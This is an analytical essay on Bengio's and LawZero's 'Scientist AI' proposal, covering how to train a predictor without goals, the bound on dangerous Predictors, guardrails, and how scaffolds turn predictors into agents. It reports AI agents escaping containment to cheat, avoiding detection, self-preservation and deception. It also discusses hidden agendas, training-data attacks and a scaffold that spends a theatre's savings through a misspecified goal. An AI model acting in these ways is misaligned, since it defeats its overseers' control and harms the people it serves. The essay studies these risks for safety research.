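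The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still less consistent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were just as inconsistent or more so.

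Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are some evidence against Soares's picture, in which the ability to do long tasks comes with persistent wanting. But they measured only the pattern of the models' errors, and an agent can behave inconsistently while pursuing a single goal, as a burglar does when he tries a different window each night. The models had also learned from both human text and rewards, so the results don't show which of these produced any goals the models had.

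In an experiment that comes closer to inner search, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to predict the steps of an optimiser, a program that repeatedly moves towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, inconsistency came to dominate their remaining error. The researchers say that language models aren't optimisers before reinforcement learning and have to be trained to act as one. But these networks were trained on an optimiser's steps, so the experiment shows how well a network can imitate a search it was given, and can't show whether a predictor would start searching on its own behalf.

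The behaviour of more recent agents is harder to describe as accidental. Bengio's post discusses AI agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Bengio hypothesises that the combination of imitation and reward explains this behaviour, and expects larger models with longer training to search more effectively for ways to reach their goals. Bengio also reports, in the conference talk abstract *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, that deception and self-preservation have become more frequent as AIs have improved at reasoning and planning. This fits the view that capability brings goals, but it fits equally well with the view that reward brings both, because developers use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and planning.

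### Systems trained in neither way

None of these experiments involves a general system trained neither to imitate people nor to seek rewards, which is what Bengio wants to build. Neural networks that forecast the weather are narrower systems of roughly this kind. They learn from past measurements, and the best of them rival the conventional simulations run by national weather services. None is known to have resisted shutdown. They are a good reason to doubt that skill at prediction always produces goals.

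However, a weather network does not represent people, computers or itself, so it could not represent the goal of influencing its operators, let alone pursue it. A general predictor would need a detailed model of agents to forecast what they do, so it would already contain much of what an agent needs. To test whether it also had preferences, researchers could ask it many questions that have several equally accurate answers, as with the forecasts of a bank run. If its answers kept favouring the same kind of outcome, something other than the evidence would be determining them.

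## How a predictor might be trained without acquiring goals

LawZero plans to train its Predictor from random weights. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a randomly initialised network has no coherent goals, because keeping to a goal requires coordination that is very unlikely to arise by chance. They want the trained network to be something like an idealised scientist, who cares only about understanding the world. The danger is that the network could pick up goals during training. In July 2026 Bengio's team published a formal argument that a certain way of training makes this very improbable. The accompanying press release, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the argument as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

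### Separating claims from facts

A language model that learns to continue human text learns what people say, including when they are lying or selling something. Bengio's team would therefore rewrite the text before training on it, a step they call contextualization, so that every record takes one of two forms. A factual record states a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven theorem. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, the record that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth is true, although his claim is false. "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, also becomes a true record once someone adds the speaker's name.

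The truth of each claim then becomes a latent variable, which the model has to infer because the data don't contain it directly. Whenever a record reports a claim, "the claim is true" must be one of the possible explanations. A second network, the Explainer, generates others, such as that the author had something to sell. The Predictor assigns each explanation a probability, and training favours explanations that account well for the records.

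Suppose 10,000 web pages state that a certain tea cures colds, a claim to which the Predictor at first gives a probability of 10%. If the tea worked, there would be a 50% chance of so many pages. If it didn't, there would still be a 40% chance, because the manufacturer pays for advertising. The new probability is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 12%.

A model that only imitated the pages would recommend the tea. The Predictor has learned much more about the manufacturer than about colds.

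Someone has to decide which records should be in the factual form. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. The formal paper is stricter and treats scientific theories that people communicate as claims, which the Predictor may judge true on the evidence. This is safer, because training treats anything in the factual form as certain, but it leaves very few factual records about history, psychology or politics. In those fields, the Predictor has to learn the factual form from other subjects and from practice at judging whether claims are true. The formal paper lists this as a premise to test experimentally.

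When Bengio presented the idea in November 2025, an audience member asked whether an attacker could exploit it by planting false text. Bengio replied that doubtful text would enter the training data only as a statement found on a certain website on a certain date. Planted pages would then work much like the tea advertisements. An attacker who corrupted the program that assigns the labels could do far more damage, and the formal argument doesn't cover that case.

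Relabelling also partly answers an objection in *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post criticising the 2025 design, which argues that such a model would be hard to train without human text and that human text brings back an AI able to play a malicious character. The Predictor would have to model what such a character would write, because it learns to predict communication acts, and Bengio's team argues that one could recover ordinary next-word prediction from it. But a question in the factual form is about what is true, so the answer need not match what any character would say. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public use only the factual form and would exclude questions about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a certain drug, though whoever controls the form of the questions could still get the Predictor to produce what the malicious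 character would write.

### Aiming at the Bayesian posterior

Training needs a target. The team's choice is the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is the dataset of n records, and the result is the probability of statement y given context x. The prior covers an enormous range of theories about what causes what, and it favours short ones. In the simplest version, each additional bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability. The data then raise the probability of theories that predicted them well.

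Suppose two theories about a bridge cable fit all past measurements equally well, and one is a single bit shorter. The shorter theory gets a weight of 2/3 and the longer one 1/3. If the shorter gives the cable a 90% chance of lasting ten years and the longer gives it 30%, the posterior is

2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 30% = 70%.

An engineer might want to test the cable to find out which theory is right, but the Predictor, as Fornasiere and colleagues describe it, has no drive to resolve the uncertainty and averages the theories' predictions.

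Nobody can carry out this calculation exactly, because there are too many theories. The team would train a neural network to approximate it, using a loss that is zero only if every answer matches the posterior. The posterior can be wrong when the data are poor, but it is honest in the narrow sense that its answer to a question is the probability that the prior and the data support, with no separate step for choosing what to report.

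Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch. Developers could instead continue training an existing language model on relabelled data. This would be much cheaper and might make the model more honest, but they would lose the guarantees because the model would already have learned from people's goals and from rewards.

### Keeping effects out of training

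A network could approach this target and still learn to steer if something in training favoured steering. The formal paper therefore forbids any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor for the effects of its answers, whether real, predicted or hoped for. Informally, this is what consequence-invariance means.

The rule excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also excludes the common practice of trying out several saved versions of a model and keeping the one that makes the fewest errors in use. If one version's forecasts led shops to stock more predictable products, that version would make fewer errors, and the developers would unknowingly select it for its influence. Under the rule, developers may compare versions only on fixed data.

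The Predictor may still learn about effects without aiming for them. LawZero illustrates the difference with a footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. The problem arises because the footballer gains from being right and can influence the match. A forecaster who gained nothing from the result could still predict accurately how a player with that incentive would behave.

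One way to build the rule into training is to split the loss into two parts. The first part fits the Predictor's beliefs about how the world works to past records. The second makes its forecasts follow from those beliefs, while a stop-gradient prevents errors in the forecasts from changing the beliefs. The team has not yet analysed whether this construction satisfies its formal definition of consequence-invariance.

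LawZero announced that the method involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the loss penalises the same miscalibration that deception would need. That is a fair description of the training loss, but a competitor who tunes forecasts on live results uses information that this method does not use until the next training run, which could matter in a fast-changing market.

### Predictions that people act on

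People act on predictions, so an accurate Predictor must account for the effects of its own answers. The formal paper handles this by distinguishing learning that the Predictor gave an answer from setting the answer from outside. Suppose a Predictor normally gives a dam a 0.1% chance of failing within a month. If we hear that it has answered 5%, we should suspect that the engineers have found cracks. If somebody types in 5% by hand, people will still leave the valley, but we have learned nothing about the dam. The second case is an intervention, written do(release 5%), and it can change the probabilities the Predictor assigns to later events but not to earlier ones.

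For each possible answer q, we can then ask for

Q(y | x, do(release q)),

the probability of y if people were to see the answer q. This has one correct value even when several forecasts would make themselves true, as with the run on a bank. Fornasiere and colleagues would train the estimator only on questions of this kind, for many values of q, so that training never favours releasing one value over another. They call the accurate evaluation of such hypothetical questions an open problem. Most of the answers in question are ones that nobody has ever released, so there is little direct evidence about their effects. The formal paper suggests setting up small artificial situations in which predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to the data.

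Bengio and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy in 2025, which is to stipulate in the question that the answer will have no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. This keeps the answer from being self-fulfilling, but the answer then describes a world in which nobody reads it and may be wrong in a world where people do. They also proposed using a second copy of the system to judge whether revealing the answer could cause harm.

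When each of several forecasts would come true if released, the system needs a way to choose one. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as releasing the forecast that commits least about the future. The formal paper also allows the scaffold to release the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. In the bank example, the self-consistent forecasts of a run were 10%, 60% and 90%. If "commits least" means closest to 50%, the first rule selects 60%, and the bank will probably fail. The second rule selects 10%. A rule that ignores consequences is therefore not always safer, and a preference for less harm seems acceptable when it is written in code that people can read.

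### The random walk

The formal definition of consequence-invariance rests on symmetry. Consider any way of swapping future outcomes that leaves the past alone and changes no prior probabilities, such as exchanging heads and tails in all future tosses of a fair coin. If we call the swap σ, a Predictor is consequence-invariant when

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such swap and every question. This resembles the symmetry test for goal-directedness, but it swaps the outcomes themselves and not their values.

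The team illustrates the definition with a random walk. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each move, the Predictor publishes a probability that the marker will step right, and any probability it publishes between 25% and 75% becomes the true one. The Predictor could therefore steer the marker without ever making an inaccurate forecast.

Reflecting the line in a mirror is one of the permitted swaps. For a marker at position z, invariance then requires that

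Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

The forecasts at −2 and 2 must therefore add up to 100%, and the forecast at 0 must be 50%. The table gives the forecasts of a Predictor that steers as much as it can.

| Marker's position | Forecast of a right step, steering towards 3 | Forecast of a right step, steering towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |

Steering towards 3 breaks both conditions, as does steering towards any other nonzero target g, if the Predictor pushes the marker towards g from both sides. Steering towards 0 satisfies both conditions, so an invariant Predictor may do it. In the long run, the marker then spends about 78% of its time at −1, 0 or 1. Without steering, it would typically be about 100 steps away after 10,000 moves.

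Bengio's team acknowledges that invariance under the mirror swap does not stop a Predictor from steering towards a target that the swap leaves in place, such as 0. A Predictor would also pass if it pushed the marker away from 0 on both sides, or held it near 3 on the right and near −3 on the left. If the marker were the change in a share price, invariance would prevent a Predictor from favouring a rise over a fall, but not from favouring a calm market over a turbulent one, because the swap reverses price changes without altering their size. A preference for a predictable world is one of the things the method is meant to avoid, so the ban on rewarding effects would have to prevent it.

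More symmetries give more protection. In the team's second example, the marker moves around a ring from a random starting point. Rotating the ring is then also a permitted swap, and because it moves every position, an invariant Predictor can't steer towards any of them. The symmetries are less obvious for real harms. It is hard to say, for example, what the equally probable counterpart of an AI copying itself to an outside server would be. The team writes that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist and how many of them a question can express, but does not analyse this.

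### The bound on dangerous Predictors

A network with random weights makes lopsided errors, so it won't be invariant itself. The formal argument therefore requires only the training process to be invariant. The next step is to assess how likely that process is to produce a dangerous Predictor.

Designers first specify a harmful event H. A guardrail then compares the estimated probability of H if the scaffold releases an answer with the probability if it releases nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it. A Predictor is defined as dangerous if, despite the guardrail, its answers together raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Log-odds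 are log(p/(1 − p)), and an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds, for example from one in a million to two in a million.

The argument sorts Predictors into bands with nearly the same loss, so that it compares Predictors of similar accuracy. It then uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the fraction of dangerous Predictors within a band.

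At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If no band contained more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion, and training multiplied that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. By definition, the dangerous fraction in each band after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The probability is an average of these fractions over the bands, so it can't be higher than that.

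The theorem holds, but the case for safety also depends on the two factors being small, and nobody can compute either of them directly. R_shell is particularly hard to estimate because a trained Predictor belongs to a low-loss band that random weights almost never reach. Researchers therefore couldn't learn what is typical of that band just by generating random networks.

The reason to expect a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many errors that all serve the same plan. The formal paper imagines a Predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To damage 100 healthy users gradually, it might have to misjudge 100 critical turns in each user's conversations. If 1% of Predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be

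0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

The team stresses that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because errors in a neural network often have a common cause. Suppose one network in 10,000 fails to learn that flattery can make a lonely person dependent. That network might misjudge all 10,000 turns for that one reason, and the dangerous fraction would then be nearer to 10⁻⁴.

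### How rarity depends on the threshold

An appendix to the formal paper calculates how rare dangerous Predictors are in an idealised case. It represents a Predictor's errors as an arrow in d-dimensional space, with roughly one dimension for each question the Predictor could get wrong. Predictors in the same band have arrows of about the same length, and the isotropic case treats every direction as equally likely. Only m of the dimensions matter for harm. The share of the arrow's squared length that lies in those m dimensions, v, is m/d on average.

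If a Predictor is dangerous only when v reaches a threshold above that average, the dangerous fraction is at most

exp[−(d/2) × D(v, m/d)],

where

D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

If d = 1,000,000 and m = 100, the average share is 0.0001. With a danger threshold of 0.01, D is about 0.0362 and the bound is about e⁻¹⁸¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. With a threshold of 0.0002, D is about 0.0000386 and the bound is about e⁻¹⁹, or a few in a billion.

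Training may then enrich the dangerous fraction. The team expects the logarithm of this enrichment to be of the same order as m, so in this example it could be a factor of e¹⁰⁰. Multiplying e⁻¹⁸¹⁰⁰ by that factor makes no practical difference, but multiplying e⁻¹⁹ by it gives e⁸¹, which is uninformative as a bound because no probability can exceed 1. With this enrichment, the threshold has to be above roughly 0.00036, or 3.6 times the average share, for the bound to fall below 1. The appendix adds corrections for the number of different harmful patterns and for any leaning in the initial weights, which can raise that figure.

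The argument therefore depends on how far a dangerous Predictor must differ from an ordinary one, and we have no measurement of that. The number of dimensions is also uncertain. A network answers related questions with the same weights, so a million questions may allow far fewer than a million independent errors. If the effective number of dimensions were 10,000, with m still 100, the average share would be 0.01. A Predictor at the first threshold would then be typical, and the bound would offer no protection. The team acknowledges that the exponent can fall sharply if harmful errors lie along directions in which many Predictors of similar loss differ.

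### Testing the assumptions

The team expects C_bad to be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. Training could make them more common only if danger happened to correlate with something that does affect training, such as the gradients. To test for this, the team proposes taking networks with nearly equal loss, choosing a harmless property to stand in for danger, and checking whether the gradients or other features of training predict which networks have that property. Adding noise to training might dilute accidental concentrations of dangerous Predictors, but its effect on C_bad still needs study.

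The bound applies only to harms that require many coordinated errors or a few very large ones. It probably covers a plan to win influence over thousands of people, but it does not cover a single ordinary mistake by a guardrail, even if that mistake lets another AI escape.

The formal paper separately assumes that even a perfect copy of the posterior is safe enough with the guardrail in place. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, so small risks can accumulate. For example, it might allow any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.01. If 1,000 answers each come close to that limit and their effects add up, the log-odds rise by nearly 10. The odds then grow about 22,000-fold, from one in a million to roughly 2%. A designer would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each answer. The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice,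 which is doubtful when the question is whether to evacuate a valley.

If the posterior is safe and the Predictor becomes accurate enough, the system is safe in the limit without any assumption about C_bad. The bound also applies to imperfect Predictors before that limit, which are the only kind developers will ever have.

The posterior also needs a prior that includes the truth. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an earlier attempt at a similar guarantee, assumes that the true theory has a positive prior probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory then never falls below δ times its prior probability. If the true theory starts at one in 1,000 and δ is 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance that its posterior probability never falls below one in 100,000. A cautious guardrail could therefore take account of every theory with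 a posterior probability above that level. The 2026 argument similarly assumes that at least one correct causal model is among the theories, on the ground that any known scientific model can be written as a computer program.

They also assume that the prior and the data are neutral. Someone could in principle choose the data so that an honest posterior would lead people towards a harmful outcome. The Predictor would then be doing exactly what it was trained to do, so the bound would not reveal the problem.

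### Ten bits of hidden agenda

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued more directly from the prior. They considered theories that explain the data but also contain hidden goals, a concern for which they cite the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Adding a goal makes a theory longer, and 10 extra bits reduce its prior probability by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. They expected an elaborate agenda to take many more bits and to use up computing power, which would make the theory's predictions worse and lower its probability further.

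If such a theory fits the data exactly as well as the honest one, it gets about a thousandth of the honest theory's weight. Because the posterior averages over theories, such a theory could then shift a forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points. This is less reassuring if there are many possible agendas. There are 1,024 ways to add 10 bits, and if every one encoded a goal, together they would weigh as much as the honest theory. Most would presumably be nonsense, though, and different goals would often shift forecasts in different directions.

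Better predictions can also easily outweigh the penalty. With a million records, a theory that predicted each record 0.0007% better would offset the factor of 1,024. A 100-bit agenda would need an improvement of only 0.007% per record. So whether theories with agendas fit the data worse, as Bengio and colleagues expect, matters more than how long the agendas are.

A preference for short descriptions can even favour a system that searches for ways to reach a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the example of a long and complicated maze. Listing every turn takes a long description, while a general method for solving mazes can be short. If the maze had 1,000 left-or-right turns, the list would take 1,000 bits, and a 300-bit maze-solving program would have a prior probability 2⁷⁰⁰ times higher. The paper also suggests that such optimisers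 are more likely to arise in tasks that benefit from modelling people, as a general predictor's task does.

The 2026 argument no longer needs agents to be improbable. If the evidence suggests that a malicious actor is at work, the posterior should reflect that, and the guardrail's estimate of harm should rise. The posterior can contain a model of such an actor, just as a detective can have a theory about a murderer. The danger comes from a trained network that departs from the posterior in a coordinated way, so the argument now relies on the rarity of such errors rather than the length of theories. This is an improvement because it doesn't penalise the Predictor for understanding agents, but it replaces a simple calculation about bits with two quantities that are much harder to estimate.

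### Inner search and unreported knowledge

Training might still produce a network that searches for answers with good effects, even though nothing rewarded it for doing so. Bengio's team replies that the bound holds whatever the origin of the dangerous behaviour. Such behaviour would require the same coordinated pattern of wrong safety judgements whether it came from a hidden optimiser, an ordinary approximation error or a mistaken belief. The loss penalises each departure from the posterior, and the pattern is rare among Predictors with similar loss.

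This reply works if the rarity estimate already accounts for inner search. The definition of R_shell does, because it includes every dangerous Predictor whatever its internal structure, but the isotropic calculation treats coordination as a coincidence among many separate errors. A search process is good at coordinating many outputs, and a compact one in the weights could shift thousands of answers in the same direction. The most important open question about the bound is how often networks with low loss contain such a process and use it to choose outputs for their effects on people.

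A related objection is that the network's answers might not reflect what it has learned, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. For example, a network might be trained on warehouse camera footage and inspectors' reports. If a thief replaces the goods with empty boxes that look the same from the front, the network may detect from the thief's movements that the boxes are empty. But if it has learned to predict reports, it will still output that the goods are there, because an inspector would say so. More training on reports doesn't help, because nobody has labelled the cases in which the inspectors are wrong.

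The Scientist AI treats "the goods are there" and "the inspector reported that the goods are there" as separate statements, both expressed in plain language. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this differs from the usual version of the problem, in which the network's internal variables have no labels and researchers don't know where to look. The Predictor can answer questions about statements it has never seen because it has learned what the words in them mean. It also has to use its estimates of unobserved facts to explain the records, so a false estimate should make its explanations worse.

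Bengio's talk presented a limited guarantee, that the Predictor may withhold what it knows but will not lie when it is confident. He doesn't claim to have solved the whole problem. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". If it answers "unknown" about a possible harm, the guardrail should block the action, so withheld knowledge makes the system less useful but not less safe. For uncertain events, the Predictor can be asked whether the probability of harm lies between, for example, 90% and 95%, which is either true or false given the data and the prior.

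The formal paper defines "will not lie" using a tolerance ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the Predictor fails when it gives a probability above 95% and the posterior is below 90%, or when it gives one below 5% and the posterior is above 10%. With enough training, the share of questions on which it fails approaches zero. This follows quickly from the paper's assumption that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. The result is also weaker than Bengio's phrase suggests, because it concerns the share of all questions, and the rare failures could include the question on which a disaster depends.

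The meaning of a statement might also drift during training, so that "this action is harmless" comes to mean something slightly different inside the network. When an audience member asked which part of the programme would be hardest, Bengio named this one. The formal paper argues that a meaning private to the network would fit badly with all the paraphrases, translations and contradictions in the data. Researchers can check for drift by asking the same question in several ways. If the Predictor assigns a probability of 90% to "the drug is safe" and 60% to "the drug is dangerous", it is probably not using those words in their ordinary sense.

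Finally, the network could have beliefs that it can't put into words, and the team concedes that its method doesn't cover them. A hidden process that used such beliefs would have to either appear in the explanations or cause coordinated errors, and for coordinated errors the team again relies on the bound. The team's answers to both objections are therefore only as strong as its estimates of R_shell and C_bad.

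### What experiments could settle

The formal paper proposes tests of its assumptions but reports no results from a trained Predictor. LawZero cites a finding by Anthropic that training on text which mentions undesirable behaviour makes a model more likely to reproduce it. That supports the diagnosis, but it isn't evidence that relabelling fixes the problem. A direct test would be to train two models on the same text, one with labels and one without, and compare how often they deceive. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he wants to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch, and to fine-tune larger ones, to see whether honesty improves without a loss of capability.

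The LessWrong critique responds to the 2025 design, so it doesn't address the bound. One of its doubts is that it may be impossible to construct a formal language to describe reality. This doubt is weaker now that the design expresses its theories mainly in natural language. The difficulty now is whether the network's words keep their ordinary meanings, which the checks with paraphrases and contradictions could test.

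Researchers could also look for dangerous Predictors directly by training many networks, sorting them by loss and checking whether any make coordinated errors about safety. Finding many in a narrow band of loss would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would prove much less. If 1,000 independently trained networks all passed a reliable test, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such networks are dangerous, but we couldn't conclude that the fraction is as low as one in a billion.

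## What a predictor cannot do alone, and how it can be made into an agent

If training produces a Predictor without goals, somebody still has to act on its predictions. A Predictor can estimate whether a drug will work, but it can't order the chemicals, recruit the patients or notice that a freezer has failed. The more of these jobs a company gives to software, the closer the whole system comes to being an agent.

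### A research cycle in which people run the experiments

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described how a system without goals could do much of the work of science. The system starts from observations and assigns probabilities to theories that might explain them. It then proposes experiments to help tell the theories apart. People run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle repeats.

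The best experiments are those with the highest expected information gain, meaning the amount by which the result is likely to reduce uncertainty about the theories. For an experiment with result R and a set of possible theories T, the gain is

gain = H(R) − H(R | T),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(R) is the uncertainty about the result now, and H(R | T) is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which theory was true.

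Suppose fish are dying in a lake, either because the water has too little oxygen or because a factory is poisoning it, and the two theories are equally probable. Researchers could pump air into a netted-off corner of the lake and see whether the fish there survive. Or they could wait for a hot week, when the warmer water would hold less oxygen, and see whether more fish die.

| Experiment | Result | Probability if oxygen is low | Probability if there is poison | Expected gain |
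|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump in air | Fish survive | 90% | 20% | 0.40 bits |
| Wait for a hot week | Deaths rise | 70% | 50% | 0.03 bits |

With the air pump, the overall chance that the fish survive is 55%, which gives an entropy of 0.99 bits. If we knew the true theory, the average entropy would be 0.60 bits, so the expected information gain is about 0.40 bits. If the fish survive, the probability of the oxygen theory rises from 50% to 82%, and if they die, it falls to 11%. The result of the hot week is almost as hard to predict, with an entropy of 0.97 bits, but most of that uncertainty would remain even if we knew what was wrong with the lake, so being unsure of an experiment's result isn't enough to make the experiment informative.

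There are far too many possible experiments to score one by one, so Bengio and colleagues would train a generator to propose informative experiments more often than uninformative ones. To reduce the computation, they would train another network to estimate the gain from simulated results. For each training example, the system picks an experiment, draws a theory according to its current probability, and draws a result that the theory predicts. A simulated run in which oxygen is low and the fish survive contributes log₂(0.9/0.55), or 0.71 bits, and the average over many runs is the expected gain. The generator learns from simulated lakes, so its training doesn't reward it for what happens to a real one.

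The ranking favors neither theory by the symmetry test, since it would stay the same if the lake's owners hoped for poison instead of low oxygen. It also does not account for harm, so piping factory waste into a healthy lake would rank high because it would be very informative. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues would pass every proposed experiment through a guardrail. They also want to exclude experiments that tamper with the source of the information, for instance by changing the system's own code.

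### What it costs to keep people involved

The main drawback of this cycle is the time it takes, which varies greatly between fields. Suppose a biologist needs a day to prepare an experiment and the cells then take six days to grow. Automating the biologist's part would shorten the seven-day cycle by at most one day. But if a programmer spends ten minutes reading a proposed code change and the tests run in one minute, removing the programmer makes the cycle eleven times faster. A predictor that relies on people is therefore at the greatest disadvantage where a computer can supply the results.

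In their formal 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that passive AI systems will lose out to ones that run experiments, ask targeted questions and adapt as they go. This objection goes beyond the earlier argument that actions improve learning. An agent that gets an odd result can follow it up immediately, while a predictor addresses it only when someone thinks to ask.

The most direct rival to the cycle with people in it is an "AI Scientist" that generates hypotheses, designs experiments and interprets results by itself. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether such systems can infer new rules of nature or only simple consequences of what they have already seen. (ARIA, a British research funding agency, also supports Bengio's work.)

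AI agents performed strongly in mathematics and software in 2026. Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that dozens of AI agents had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Anthropic described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) a similar team that wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days under one researcher.

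The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A Predictor by itself would score zero, because it outputs only probabilities and the projects require finished work, such as an animation.

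These results show the value of combining all three pillars, but they don't show that the goal has to be inside the neural network. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step, so a scaffold could in principle repeatedly query a predictor for the step most likely to lead to a complete proof. Nobody has yet shown that such a system would do as well as agents trained with rewards, and it might well be slower.

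Some scientific work needs hardly any affordances. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 of the final answers right. A system that could only return answers would be very useful to physicists. But GPT-6 Astra learned partly from rewards, so its success isn't evidence that a system could reach this level without rewards.

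### How a scaffold turns a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident, by putting it in the same kind of loop that makes agents out of language models. In a simple version, the scaffold has a list of possible actions and picks the action a with the highest value of

P(G | h, do(a)),

where G is the statement that the goal has been achieved, h is the record of events so far, and do(a) means that the scaffold carries out the action. This is the rational agent of decision theory, with a utility of 1 for achieving the goal and 0 for everything else. The Predictor supplies the probabilities and a line of code supplies the utilities.

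Suppose a theatre's manager gives such a scaffold the goal of selling every ticket for a new play, and the Predictor returns these estimates.

| Action | Probability that every ticket sells | Probability of serious harm to the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Cut prices by a third | 50% | 1% |
| Advertise on local radio | 60% | 1% |
| Buy the unsold tickets with the theatre's savings | 99% | 40% |

A scaffold that uses only the middle column will spend the theatre's savings. The Predictor reported its actual predictions in every answer and had no goal concerning the play. The mistake was in the goal given to the scaffold, which allowed a reading the manager never intended. A goal can therefore be misspecified even in a system whose only neural network has no goals.

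The parts of the converted system supply the pillars as follows.

| Part | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Intelligence |
| Written goal, and the rule for picking the best action | Goal-directedness |
| Bank account, email and other tools | Affordances |
| Record of past actions and results | Knowledge of the system's own situation, and the continuity to carry out long plans |
| Source of possible actions | More intelligence, and perhaps more goals |

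An agent built from a predictor needs a source of possible actions, which is easy to overlook. Ordinary code can rank three ideas for selling tickets but can't generate them. *AI Safety* describes an arrangement in which the scaffold receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, while the Predictor only estimates their benefits and harms. To plan for an unfamiliar problem, the scaffold has to contain some kind of learned model. If that model is an ordinary language model trained with rewards, it may introduce goals that appear nowhere in the code.

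LawZero's intended solution is to require a neutral estimator to check a generator's ideas. The formal paper adds that training should judge any learned component that selects tools or searches by whether it makes predictions more accurate, and never by its effects on the world. That rule suits a component that looks things up, but it is harder to see how it would produce a good planner for a theatre, because a theatre's plans are useful only for their effects.

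The wording of the question matters too. Asking which action would most likely produce a full house draws on the Predictor's knowledge of theatres, while asking what a ruthless promoter would do next draws on its knowledge of such people, and an accurate answer might include deceiving the manager. A scaffold that carries out such answers takes on the promoter's goals as well as the manager's.

### Whether the danger belongs to the model or to the system

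On the three-part account, dangerous agency is a property of the whole system. The same Predictor could be used in a system that serves a library and later in one that commits fraud, with no change to its weights. A safety assessment of the Predictor alone would give the same result in both cases.

But the parts aren't equally hard to obtain. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, while a basic loop like the one the theatre used is a short program that many students could write. Anyone who releases a very capable predictor has therefore done most of the work of building an agent, so an assessment before release should include tests of what the model can do in a simple scaffold. This matters most if developers publish the weights, because they then can't control what other people connect to the model.

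A converted Predictor still has an advantage over a model with goals of its own, because its goal is in code that people can read and change. This is why Bengio and colleagues want any agency to be in that code. But an auditor would need to see the system's plans as well as its goal. In the theatre example, an auditor who read "sell every ticket" would probably have approved it, because seeing a goal is much easier than foreseeing the best way to achieve it.

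### How the guardrail works

LawZero relies on the guardrail to catch bad plans. If the guardrail rejected any plan with an estimated probability of harm above 5%, the theatre would keep its savings and buy radio advertisements.

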